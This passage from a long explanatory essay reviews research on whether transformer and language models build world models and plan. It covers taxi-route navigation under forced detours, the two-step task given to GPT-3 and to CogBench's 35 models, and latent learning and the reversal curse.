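Vafa and colleagues made three training sets. For the shortest routes, they took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi records and computed the shortest path between them, which gave 2.9 million rides. For the noisy routes, they added invented traffic delays to the streets and recomputed the paths, which gave 31 million rides. For the random routes, they started anywhere, took random legal turns for up to 100 moves and labeled the stopping point as the destination, which gave 91 million rides. The model trained on shortest routes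 had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

All three models did well on ordinary trips between pairs of points that were not in the training data. Between 96 and 99 percent of their routes used only real streets and reached the destination, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97 percent of the time.

### Taking the wheel

Before each move, a program had a fixed probability of forcing a detour by replacing the model's choice with another legal turn. "Random" detours used any legal turn, while "adversarial" detours used the legal turn that the model rated least likely. The program always left enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of rides that still succeeded.

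| Training routes | Kind of detour | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy | random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest | adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy | adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The model completed 66 to 69 percent of rides in the 1 percent column, which is worse than it looks. A typical ride in the shortest-route data has about 39 moves, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each move, about two-thirds of rides ($0.99^{39} \approx 0.68$) meet no detour. A single forced turn was apparently enough to make most of the other rides fail.

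These detours force the model off its chosen route but leave every connection open, whereas Tolman's maze and CogEval's detour prompts close some connections. The model only has to recognize its new location and continue from there, so its failures are more striking and its successes are weaker evidence of planning.

### Same corner, different corner

Vafa and colleagues also proposed two measures of the map that do not depend on detours. Both compare the continuations a model allows after different histories.

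Suppose one taxi drives east and then north around a city block, while another drives north and then east, so both arrive at the same corner. If they also have the same destination, any continuation that is legal for one is legal for the other. The *compression* measure tests whether the model treats the two histories alike. It samples 30 complete continuations after one history and checks that every move in them gets a probability above 1 percent after the other. If any move does not, the pair fails.

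Now suppose a third taxi is at a different corner, and that both corners allow the same next turns, north or west. A street leads east one block north of the first corner, but one block north of the other there is only the river. "North, then east" is therefore legal only from the first corner. The *distinction* measure tests whether the model separates the histories that lead to two such corners. Its recall is the share of continuations legal from only one corner that the model accepts after that corner's history and rejects after the other. Its precision is the share of continuations the model separates in this way that are in fact legal from only that corner.

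| Training routes | Favorite next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A model can choose legal turns almost perfectly (the first column is rounded up) and still fail both measures, because one turn reveals little about where the model places the taxi. If the model confuses two corners but picks a turn that exists at both, the turn is still legal. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme example, a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. A program would need the right model of the game to predict the legal moves perfectly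 after every possible history, but it can be nearly perfect without one.

The compression score also needs careful interpretation because small errors add up. Thirty continuations of 50 moves each make 1,500 checks. If each check had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of failing, a pair would pass with probability $(1-1/2000)^{1500} \approx 0.47$, about what the random-route model scored. The score also depends on the 1 percent cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.01 percent, that model's compression rises to 0.79 and its distinction scores stay above 0.95. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every cutoff. This conclusion is convincing for the models trained on shortest and noisy routes but rather harsh on the one trained on random routes.

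### The impossible streets

The study's best-known result is a street map reconstructed from the random-route model's rides. Vafa and colleagues had the model generate 6,400 rides between randomly chosen points and tried to draw the map that those rides implied. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever a ride allowed it. When a ride made an impossible turn, the algorithm added a made-up street, choosing the one that let the ride continue legally for longest. Some streets on the resulting map are labeled northwest but run east, and others would have to pass over the surrounding blocks on bridges.

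Any model that makes mistakes will produce some false streets. As a control, the researchers took correct rides and mislabeled one turn in some of them, matching the number of rides the model had got wrong. The map built from these rides looked much closer to Manhattan than the model's map did, so the model's errors were not random.

This control doesn't cover errors in which the model loses track of its position. A mislabeled ride stays on its true course after the bad turn, but if a model with an accurate map loses track of its position, its next moves may fit a corner half a mile away. The algorithm then has to add a nonexistent street to get there. We therefore can't tell from the picture whether the model has a bad map or has a good map but is wrong about its position.

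### Why wandering helped

Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so a model trained on them has no examples of recovery to draw on after a forced turn. Random rides, by contrast, often drift away from their destinations and loop back. The same pattern appears in the board game Othello. When 10 percent of moves were replaced, a model trained on championship games completed 1 to 5 percent of games legally, while one trained on synthetic games completed 97 to 99 percent. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Keyon Vafa explains that random play includes the bad moves that champions avoid.

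The random-route model was also larger than the shortest-route one and had far more data, which might explain why it handled detours better. The noisy-route model helps rule out this explanation, since its performance on detours still collapsed even though it was the same size as the random-route model and trained for longer. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, put its total training at about 8.4 billion tokens, against 4.7 billion for the random-route model. Training on bad routes evidently helped much more than training on many good ones.

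Random routes wander so much that the shortest path from start to destination is typically only nine moves. If each model was tested on trips from its own kind of data, the random-route model had easier trips. That could inflate its scores, but it would not explain why the other models failed after one wrong turn.

A model trained to imitate efficient routes can learn what to do along those routes but almost nothing about the streets beside them. A model that learned by driving would instead make wrong turns and have to recover from them. A GPT-2 study discussed later directly compares exploratory and goal-directed training.

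### Lost with a good map

Beckmann and colleagues examined the internal activity of the released random-route model and found a much better map than its outputs had suggested. They averaged the activity over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern, then used these patterns to identify the taxi's current position with at least 90 percent accuracy at 99.6 percent of intersections. The model also used the patterns to choose turns. When the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's position with that of another intersection next to the destination, the model chose the correct turn for the new intersection in 93 percent of 200 trials, compared with none when they left the pattern alone. The activity also encoded how intersections connect. Given the activity and a proposed move, a simple readout identified the next intersection 89 percent of the time.

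Most of the errors occurred because the model lost track of its position. Its patterns for different intersections overlap, and on unusual rides the signal for the true intersection weakens until the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at a different intersection. This happens especially when a ride has already taken 60 or more moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of the rides in a test like the one used to reconstruct the map. Repeated detours lead to similar situations.

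The compression score was supposed to test whether a model represents two routes as leading to the same place, but in this analysis it mostly measured how hard the rest of the ride was. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories that led to the same corner. The model's internal position was correct for both histories in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

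Losing track of position explains only part of the detour failures. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the success rate with 75 percent adversarial detours rose only from 63 to 72 percent.

The rebuttal also leaves the original finding of a poor map largely intact for the other two models. The same reading method passed the 90 percent mark at only 13 percent of intersections for the shortest-route model and 17 percent for the noisy-route one. A trained readout got the shortest-route model's position right 92 percent of the time, so the information was partly present in its activity, but editing the activity along that readout's directions seldom changed the next turn as it should have.

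Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-route model chooses among legal turns using an internal compass, which encodes the direction of the destination and favors turns toward it. Without the compass, the model still made legal moves more than 99 percent of the time, but its success on trips of 18 to 32 moves fell from 94 to 23 percent. In a city built mostly as a grid, information about the legal turns and the rough direction of the goal is enough to recover from many wrong turns without working out a route in advance. A blockage farther along the route, as in Tolman and Honzik's maze, would be a better test of planning. So the random-route model probably has a cognitive map, but its success with detours does not establish model-based control.

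Some of the original failures also reflect too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a narrower network on the random routes for six passes through the data instead of one. With 75 percent random detours, it completed 85 percent of rides, compared with 74 percent in the original study. A second version, which also had to predict its own next internal state, completed 95 percent. The studies chose trips differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Beckmann and colleagues ran both narrow networks through the same adversarial test, and the networks scored 78 and 79 percent, compared with 63 percent for the original model.

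### Planets and Othello boards

A model with a good map should easily learn new facts about the places on it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) based a test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They fine-tuned trained models on small sets of new labels that depended only on the true state of the world, then checked whether the models' labels for other inputs were consistent with those states. For example, two Othello games that reach the same board should get the same new label.

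Their main example is a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but after fine-tuning to predict the force on each planet, it produced forces that fit no sensible law. An automated search for a formula returned a different strange equation for each of five samples of solar systems, with nested sines and no inverse-square term. The same search recovered Newton's law when applied to predictions from a simple method given the true masses and positions.

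In Othello, the trained models tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that next-token training can lead a model to keep only as much of the board as it needs to determine the legal moves. But their transfer results suggest that a transformer trained on Othello games had learned a good deal about the board. When trained to predict which color had more tiles, it reached 96 percent accuracy, against 75 percent for one trained from scratch. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping by legal moves in the taxi model, which also had an accurate map, so the grouping alone is not evidence that a model lacks a map.

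### From taxi models to general ones

The main objection to generalizing from these results is that they come from small models trained on one kind of sequence. They show that a transformer can navigate well with a poor map or badly with a good one, but not what a general language model does when trained on street descriptions, travel guides and arguments about the fastest route. A taxi model also outputs only turns, so it has to track its position internally for the whole ride. A reasoning model can write down its position after every move, which should help with the kind of error that Beckmann and colleagues found.

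Direct evidence on general models is limited and weak. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the orbits of planets in five solar systems, with the force at 10 of 450 points, and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the models weren't told that the numbers were forces, so they had to guess which physical quantity they were predicting.

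The 2024 study applied the two history measures to puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues but scored only 0.21 on compression, which here meant judging five further statements the same way after two equivalent sets of clues. The low score could mean that GPT-4 had no stable picture of the seats, but it is also compatible with a model that usually works out the seating correctly and misjudges about one statement in six, because all five pairs of judgments must match. If GPT-4 judged each statement correctly 84 percent of the time, with independent errors, its two judgments of a statement would agree with probability $0.84^2+0.16^2 \approx 0.73$, and all five pairs would agree with probability $0.73^5 \approx 0.21$.

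## The two-step task

Most of the tests so far change an environment once and look at what the subject does next. Psychologists who study people more often use the two-step task, in which the rewards change a little on every round, so one session yields hundreds of informative choices. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task with 17 adults, who each played 201 rounds in a brain scanner. Researchers have given it to language models since 2022, and the larger models tend to produce the pattern that psychologists interpret as planning. This is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because a simple habit can produce the same pattern, and the wording of the prompts makes this habit very easy to pick up.

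In each round, a player first chose between two Tibetan characters. One led to one colored screen 70 percent of the time and to another 30 percent of the time, and the other character had the opposite odds. Each screen offered two more options, which either paid money or did not. The chance of payment drifted separately for each of these four options, between 25 and 75 percent. Players knew that the first-step odds were fixed and that each character favored one of the screens, but they had to learn which screen each one favored.

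### A treasure on the wrong planet

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) presents the task to a language model as a story. A traveler boards a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship lands on the intended planet 70 percent of the time (a common transition) and on the other planet 30 percent of the time (a rare one). Each planet has two aliens, and the traveler trades with one of them for either treasure or junk.

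Suppose the traveler values the better alien on each planet at 0.5 and the other at 0.25, and both ships at 0.5. She boards the ship to X, lands on Y by chance, trades with the better alien there and gets treasure. Which ship should she take next?

With a learning rate of 0.5, a model-free learner that credits the final reward directly to its first choice raises its value for ship X from 0.5 to 0.75. It leaves ship Y at 0.5, so it boards ship X again. A model-based learner raises its value for the alien on planet Y to 0.75, then calculates each ship's value. Ship X comes to $0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.75=0.575$ and ship Y to $0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.75=0.675$, so the learner switches to ship Y, which is more likely to reach the planet where it found the treasure.

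The same arithmetic covers every outcome of a flight on ship X:

| Landing and result | Model-free value of ship X / ship Y | Next choice | Model-based value of ship X / ship Y | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet X, treasure | 0.75 / 0.50 | stay | 0.675 / 0.575 | stay |
| Planet X, junk | 0.25 / 0.50 | switch | 0.325 / 0.425 | switch |
| Planet Y, treasure | 0.75 / 0.50 | stay | 0.575 / 0.675 | switch |
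| Planet Y, junk | 0.25 / 0.50 | switch | 0.425 / 0.325 | stay |

The two learners choose differently only after a rare transition, so the task needs ships that sometimes go to the wrong destination. If every ship went to the destination it is named for, repeating rewarded choices and planning a route to the treasure would lead to the same choices.

The task is a long series of small reward revaluations, since the aliens' rewards change while the odds of flying to each planet stay fixed. Like the classic devaluation experiments, it therefore can't be used to distinguish a planner from a successor learner, because the successor learner's predictions of how often it will visit each planet stay accurate throughout.

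### Staying, switching and the mixing weight

Real players are noisy, so the analysis looks at averages. For each round, the experimenter records whether the player repeated the previous first choice, and fits a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{stay})}{1-P(\text{stay})}=\beta_0+\beta_1 R+\beta_2 C+\beta_3\,(R\times C)$$

Here $R$ is $+\tfrac12$ if the previous round was rewarded and $-\tfrac12$ if it wasn't, and $C$ is $+\tfrac12$ after a common transition and $-\tfrac12$ after a rare one. A pure model-free learner of the kind in the table has a positive $\beta_1$ and a $\beta_3$ of zero, because reward makes it repeat its first choice whether the transition was common or rare. A pure model-based learner has a positive $\beta_3$ and a $\beta_1$ near zero, because a rare transition reverses the effect of reward on that choice. The constant $\beta_0$ captures a general tendency to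 repeat the previous choice.

Daw and colleagues found both effects. Reward made people more likely to stay, and this increase was smaller after rare transitions. The first effect was reliably positive in 14 of the 17 people and the second in 10, and seven people showed both.

The regression looks back only one round. To use the whole sequence of choices, the experimenters also fitted a learner that calculates both kinds of value and blends them:

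$$Q(a)=w\,Q_{\text{MB}}(a)+(1-w)\,Q_{\text{MF}}(a)$$

A mixing weight $w$ of 0 means purely model-free control, and 1 means purely model-based control. This blend is still a standard baseline, and *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simplified version. The median weight in the 2011 study was 0.39. Every choice in the fitted learner depends on both values, so this weight is not the share of rounds on which people planned. In the example above, the two ships tie after the treasure on Y when the weight is about 0.71. Someone at 0.39 would still lean toward boarding ship X again, but less strongly than after finding treasure on X.

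The brain scans are some evidence against the idea that two separate systems each influence choice. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had linked to model-free prediction errors, reflected both model-free and model-based values, and the model-based influence on this activity was stronger in people whose choices looked more model-based.

### GPT-3 boards the spaceship

Binz and Schulz tested the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) in 200 runs of 20 rounds each, with the temperature set to 0. A program added the result of each choice to the prompt before asking for the next one, so all learning was in-context. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) reused the method and includes an example prompt. The prompt states that the aliens' chances of giving treasure change over time, then lists the ship, the planet reached, the alien and the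 result for each earlier day. The question "Do you want to take the spaceship to planet X or planet Y?" follows the list. The example doesn't mention that ships can go astray, so the model has to infer this from the list.

After a rare transition, GPT-3 was less likely to repeat its choice of ship if it had found treasure, and more likely to repeat it if it had found junk. Binz and Schulz concluded that it relied on a deliberate, model-based approach. They found this odd because the same model had given the intuitive but wrong answer to all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test.

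The statistics support a weaker conclusion. The two tests rule out a purely model-free learner of the standard kind, but a learner that combines model-free learning with planning would pass them too, so they leave open how much planning contributes. Their degrees of freedom, 1,982 and 1,814, fit a comparison of rare with common transitions among 1,984 rewarded rounds and another among 1,816 unrewarded ones. These total 3,800, exactly the number of rounds in 200 runs that had a next round. The second comparison is also fragile. Its $t$ value of 2.33 gives a $p$ value of 0.01 only in a one-sided test (0.02 in a two-sided one), and the calculation treats rounds from the same run as independent.

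If that reading of the degrees of freedom is right, GPT-3 found treasure in about 52 percent of those rounds, compared with about 50 percent expected from random choices. This result counts little against GPT-3, because hardly any strategy does well on the task. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated the original task with each learner's settings tuned to earn as much as possible. The model-based learner won 55.7 percent of rounds and the model-free one 55.8 percent. Neither did significantly better than a learner that chose at random in the first step and learned only about the second. Since planning the first step brings essentially no extra reward, a model's winnings don't show whether it plans.

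### Thirty-five models on one scale

CogBench is a set of seven psychology experiments that Coda-Forno and colleagues ran on 35 language models. In the two-step task, each model played 100 runs of 20 rounds. They measured "model-basedness" by the interaction coefficient, $\beta_3$ in the regression above, scaled so that a random player scores 0 and the average person scores 1. GPT-4 scored significantly higher than people, and the other commercial models that could do the task scored at least as high as people.

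Larger models scored higher. Neither the amount of training data nor training on computer code had a clear effect. The result on size is plausible but rests partly on guesswork, because companies often keep the sizes of their models secret and the researchers had to use the best figures they could find.

The study found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model toward answers that people prefer, were on average 11.7 percent closer to humans across the benchmark's ten behavioral measures. This overall resemblance doesn't show that feedback training makes a model plan more. A model like GPT-4 scored higher than people on the two-step task, so moving closer to them would lower its score.

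The size of the interaction also depends on how consistently a player chooses, not just on how much it plans. For example, if a player's log-odds of staying equal the difference between the ships' values in the table times a consistency factor, a pure planner with a factor of 2 stays about 55 percent of the time when planning favors staying and 45 percent when it doesn't. Its interaction, the reward effect after common transitions minus the reward effect after rare ones, is 0.20. A half-and-half learner with a factor of 10 has an interaction of 0.35. GPT-4 could therefore score higher than people by choosing more consistently, without giving any more weight to planning. A temperature of 0 removes one source of inconsistency.

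Low scores are also ambiguous, because a model-free learner scores about zero, and so does a model that always boards the same ship or picks at random. To call a small language model "model-free", we would also want to see a positive effect of reward, which the headline measure leaves out. Fitting $w$ and the consistency factor separately would help with both problems.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also let five of the models write up to 300 tokens before answering, whereas the main experiment limited replies to a single token. The planning score rose by 65 percent on average when the models were told to reason in steps, and by 119 percent when they were told to take a step back and first identify the relevant principles. The researchers describe this as an initial observation, but it is consistent with the maze results on written reasoning.

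All 35 models date from 2023 or earlier, so we can infer little from the ranking about the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. A model that can solve a 13-by-13 maze should easily estimate flight odds from a list of 20 trips and compute two weighted averages. It may also recognize the experiment, which is famous. A high score on the original version would therefore be unsurprising. A more useful test would change the task so that planning leads to different choices than strategies that only resemble it.

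### Centaur, a model of people's choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The training data, Psych-101, contains more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, including the two-step task, all written out as text. When the resulting model, Centaur, played the two-step task by itself, its runs covered much the same range as people's, from nearly pure model-free to nearly pure model-based, with mixtures in between.

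This mix shows little about how Centaur works, because fine-tuning pushed the model toward human choices by whatever means worked. A table of how often people stay after each of the four combinations of transition and reward would reproduce the average human pattern without any values or map. Centaur must have learned more than such a table, because it produces different kinds of players and predicted people well when the story featured magic carpets instead of spaceships. But a network could accurately copy a person who partly plans either by computing both kinds of value or by learning the regularities in people's choices. Distinguishing these would require testing Centaur in a situation where the human data contain no answer to copy, such as when the flight odds reverse halfway through.

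Centaur is better evidence about people, whose choices turn out to be quite predictable. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) also used a language model to study people. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, they took signs of strategy from inside the model and used them to refine classical models of human choice, which then fitted held-out behavior better.

### A habit with the right cue

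Akam and colleagues raised the objection that bears most directly on the language-model results, seven years before researchers gave GPT-3 the task. They described a learner called reward-as-cue, which uses ordinary model-free updates but treats the previous round's result as part of its current situation. Having just found treasure on Y is a different situation from having just found junk there, and the learner keeps separate values for the two ships in each. After enough practice, it settles into a fixed rule of taking the ship to the last planet if it found treasure there and the other ship if it found junk.

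A learner that follows this rule stays after treasure on X and switches after treasure on Y, like the planner in the table, and it also matches the planner after junk. But it is responding to a cue and never works out where a ship is likely to go.

Akam and colleagues did not think this undermines the human studies. In the original task, the location of the last reward is only a weak hint about which first choice is better, so a reward-as-cue learner acquires only a weak preference and shows a weak interaction. People also play only a couple of hundred rounds, after hearing how the task works. Akam and colleagues worried mainly about animals, which train for much longer and on versions with clearer rewards.

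GPT-3 had only 20 rounds, so it can't have learned the rule by trial and error either. It didn't need to, because names like "the spaceship to planet Y" include the destination, whereas Tibetan characters don't indicate which screen they lead to. If a model reads a line ending with treasure on planet Y and then continues with the option that mentions planet Y, it produces the largest interaction the regression can register. It can do this without knowing that ships go to the other planet 30 percent of the time, and without comparing two expected values.

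Using the name could be called a modest kind of planning, since the name conveys what leads to what and a sensible planner would use it. A planner and a word-matcher therefore make the same choices in this version, so the GPT-3 result can't count as evidence for one over the other. The same is true of CogBench's scores, since CogBench used the same kind of prompt.

The task could separate a planner from a word-matcher if the ship to X usually landed on Y and the ship to Y usually landed on X. After treasure on Y, a planner that has noticed the pattern boards the ship to X, while a word-matcher boards the ship to Y. An even better version could also reverse the odds from time to time. Akam and colleagues suggested this, and *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment that does it. When the connections change as well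 as the rewards, no fixed rule for choosing the next ship from the last treasure keeps working. The reversals would also test transition revaluation, on which a successor learner should struggle.

A regression on the existing data that includes earlier rounds could also tell a reward-as-cue learner from a planner, because the reward-as-cue learner responds only to the last round, while a planner's values depend on many earlier ones. It would not tell a planner from what Akam and colleagues call a latent-state learner, which assumes that one planet is currently the rich one, updates that belief after every result and boards whichever ship goes with it. This learner's choices look almost exactly like a planner's, even in the original task. Comparing how well each learner fitted the choices did separate the two, but with simulated data from ten sessions of 10,000 rounds each, whereas GPT-3 played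 4,000 rounds in all.

Even a model-free learner can show some interaction. When the learner strongly prefers one ship, that ship is usually the better one, and the better ship produces more treasure after common transitions and more junk after rare ones. The learner tends to choose the same ship again after these rounds because it already preferred that ship. The effect was tiny in the original task and large in a version with more reliable ships and clearer rewards. Adding a regression term for whether the previous choice was the better one removes the effect. CogBench's three-term regression has no such correction, though the distortion is probably small with the original odds. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) gives further examples of how minor design changes alter what each kind of learner should do. This is a good reason to simulate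 the learners on any new version before testing a language model with it.

### Planning learned by a model-free method

The other objection starts from a network whose training was model-free. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network, which carries activity forward from each step to the next, on many short games of a modified two-step task. Training adjusted the network's weights to favor choices that had earned more reward than expected. When the researchers froze the weights and let the network play new games, its choices showed a perfectly model-based pattern.

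At the start of each ten-round game, one of the two second-stage states was randomly chosen to give a reward 90 percent of the time, while the other did so 10 percent of the time. Storing the better state in the weights would not have helped, because the other state was better in about half of the later games. But the network also received its last action and last reward as inputs, so its activity could keep track of the better state from round to round. Training therefore favored weights that made this activity change in a useful way after each result. The first-step probabilities were 75 and 25 percent in every game, so the weights could store them permanently.

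Training produces a second learning procedure, which runs in the network's activity without changing the weights. It can also be much faster than the procedure that created it. After a single reward, the network has a 90 percent chance of having found the good state. If it has, the action that favors this state is rewarded 70 percent of the time, against 30 percent for the other action. Wang and colleagues used these clearer odds to make planning worthwhile, a concern that Kool and colleagues addressed in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016). When Wang's team withheld the reward input, the network did no better than chance.

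Model-based control is defined by how an agent arrives at a choice, regardless of where the ability came from. A network that has learned to plan in its activity is therefore arguably planning, even if its training was model-free, although its success could also be read as discrediting the test. People can plan even though evolution, which has no foresight, built their brains. A language model with fixed weights that reads a list of past flights is in much the same position as Wang's frozen network, and its training method doesn't settle whether it plans.

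The reply is right about training, but it depends on the network having learned to plan. Wang's task has only two possible worlds, one where the first state is good and one where the second is. A network could behave perfectly by tracking which world it is in and taking a set action for each, without predicting where any action leads. Such a network would be another example of the latent-state learner. Wang and colleagues cite Akam's paper for other interpretations. Akam and colleagues do not count the latent-state learner as model-based, though they grant that its belief about the hidden state is a kind of world model and compare it to a successor representation. They prefer to think of a spectrum rather than two separate categories.

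This workaround is less useful in a harder version of the task, where the first-step odds sometimes reverse and a signal announces the change. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) used this version to test an agent made of two recurrent networks. The networks learn together from reward, with one penalty that keeps one of them simple and another that keeps their choices similar. With some settings of the penalties, the main network showed the model-based pattern and the simple one showed the model-free pattern. Over a wide range of other settings, the agent's behavior fell in between, as people's does. A mixing weight between 0 and 1 can therefore come from a single training objective and need not reflect two built-in learning methods.

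Even this agent could be choosing its actions from a short stored list. Two sets of odds, two states and two results make eight situations, and a list with one preferred action for each would reproduce the planner's pattern from one round to the next. The argument for planning becomes stronger as the number of situations grows beyond what the system could have stored, and the two-step task has too few. A language model would find it much harder to rely on stored answers in a task with a dozen planets, ships whose odds change, and routes that need several flights.

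### Planners who misunderstand the task

The opposite error is also possible. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare argued that much of the apparently model-free behavior in people comes from planning with a wrong model. Suppose a traveler believes that some ships are lucky and improve her chances with any alien. When ship X makes a rare trip to planet Y and she finds treasure, she gives the ship some of the credit and boards it again. She is planning from her beliefs about the world, but the regression shows an effect of reward, and the fitted $w$ falls below 1.

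Feher da Silva and Hare showed with simulations that purely model-based players with mistaken beliefs can look as if they mix model-based and model-free strategies, and they found signs that many participants misunderstand the task. When they gave people more detailed instructions, with a story that explained why the first step sometimes goes wrong, choices became primarily model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence. If that holds generally, the median weight of 0.39 from 2011 partly reflects how well the 17 participants understood the task.

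The same doubt applies to CogBench's scale, where a score of 1 stands for the average person. A language model that scores above 1 may understand the task better than people who received thin instructions, without being any more inclined to plan. A model that scores low may be planning with a false idea of how the ships work, because the prompt never mentions stray flights. Centaur learned from people's choices, so it will have learned their misunderstandings too.

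An experimenter can check this easily with a language model. Before scoring the choices, the experimenter could ask the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, how often each ship reaches its planet and whether the ship affects the trade, and then compare the model's choices with those of a planner that holds the stated beliefs. The model's answers may not match what drives its choices. But if that planner predicts the choices better than the usual blend does, a low $w$ would be a poor reason to call the model habitual.

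## Latent learning: two studies with opposite conclusions

In the two-step task, any round can bring a reward, but latent learning happens before an agent has any use for what it learns. Tolman's rats, for example, ran a maze for ten days before they found food there. Two recent studies looked for latent learning in language models. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) concluded that models mostly lack it. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) concluded that models have it. Their findings hardly conflict, because the two studies measured different things under the same name. The first study is much closer to Tolman's experiment.

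### Plato taught Aristotle

Lampinen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, start from a failure that Berglund and colleagues (2024) named the reversal curse. A model trained on a fact in one direction often can't answer a question about it in the other direction. The usual shorthand is that a model learns "A is B" but not "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that the shorthand can mislead, because swapping the names doesn't always give a true statement. For example, "Plato taught Aristotle" implies that Aristotle's teacher was Plato, but not that Aristotle taught Plato.

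Suppose a model trains on documents that state this fact and then ask whom Plato taught. There are four ways to test it afterward, and Lampinen and colleagues predict the following results:

| Question | With the fact in the prompt | Without the fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | right | right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | right | usually wrong |

The bottom right cell tests latent learning, and two of the others are its controls. If the model can say whom Plato taught without the sentence in its prompt, it has stored the fact in its weights. If it can say who taught Aristotle with the sentence in its prompt, it can reverse the relation. A model that passes both controls but fails the test has stored the fact and can reverse the relation, but doesn't do so from memory.

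More generally, let $x$ be a text, $t$ a question about it and $f(x,t)$ the answer. Training on $x$, $t$ and $f(x,t)$ together teaches a model to answer $t$ about $x$ later, even without the text. The claim is that this generally does not teach the model $f(x,t')$ for a different question $t'$, even if the model has learned to answer $t'$ about other texts. This is plausible because a training step that makes "Aristotle" more likely after "Plato taught" does nothing to make "Plato" more likely after a question about Aristotle's teacher.

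### Codebooks and reversals

The researchers trained fairly small transformers from scratch, so they controlled every fact in the training data. For the reversal test, they invented 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse, such as "fiercer than" and "meeker than". The training data included all 20,000 facts in the forward direction and 19,800 of them in reverse, which is plenty of evidence that the relations are reversible. The models scored close to zero on the 200 reversals left out of training.

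The codebook test does the same with a simple code. Each of 4,096 codebooks assigns an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some training documents list a codebook's definition, some show a message encoded with it, and some do both. For certain codebooks, the researchers left some pairs out of every encoded message, so the models saw those pairs only in definitions. The models then had to encode a message made only of input symbols from those pairs, given the codebook's name but not its definition.

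Again the models scored near zero. Yet they could recite the definition, including the unused pairs, and encode the same symbols when the definition was in the prompt. They could also encode new messages from memory if the messages used only symbols they had practiced with that codebook. So the unused pairs were in the weights, but the models could not use them for a different purpose. A model that first wrote out the definition and then encoded the message should pass, because it can do each step, but the test required it to encode the message immediately.

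In a third test, built on a made-up system of categories and properties, the models did fairly well on missing facts when associations pointed to the answer. If other birds have wings, a model can guess that eagles do without having combined any statements. Scores fell when the researchers took the wrong options from the same branch of the system, which gave them similar associations. Lampinen and colleagues also use associations to explain some apparent successes in earlier work. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on separate documents stating that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to reply as Latent's AI, the model sometimes answered in German. A chain of associations from Latent to Pangolin to German might be enough to explain this apparent latent learning, and success rates in such studies are usually low.

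### Fifteen goals and five bystanders

The gridworld test is the one most like putting a rat in a maze. Lampinen and colleagues modeled it on experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty wandered past food and water. When the experimenters later returned the rats to the maze hungry or thirsty, they went quickly to the food or water they needed.

Here an agent moves through a maze of small rooms and sees only the 25 squares around it. Each maze contains 20 objects. During training, 15 of them serve as goals ("go to the blue pyramid"), and the agent passes the other five but is never sent to them. The five differ from maze to maze, so the agent learns to look for each of them in other mazes. In the test, the agent has to go to one of the five.

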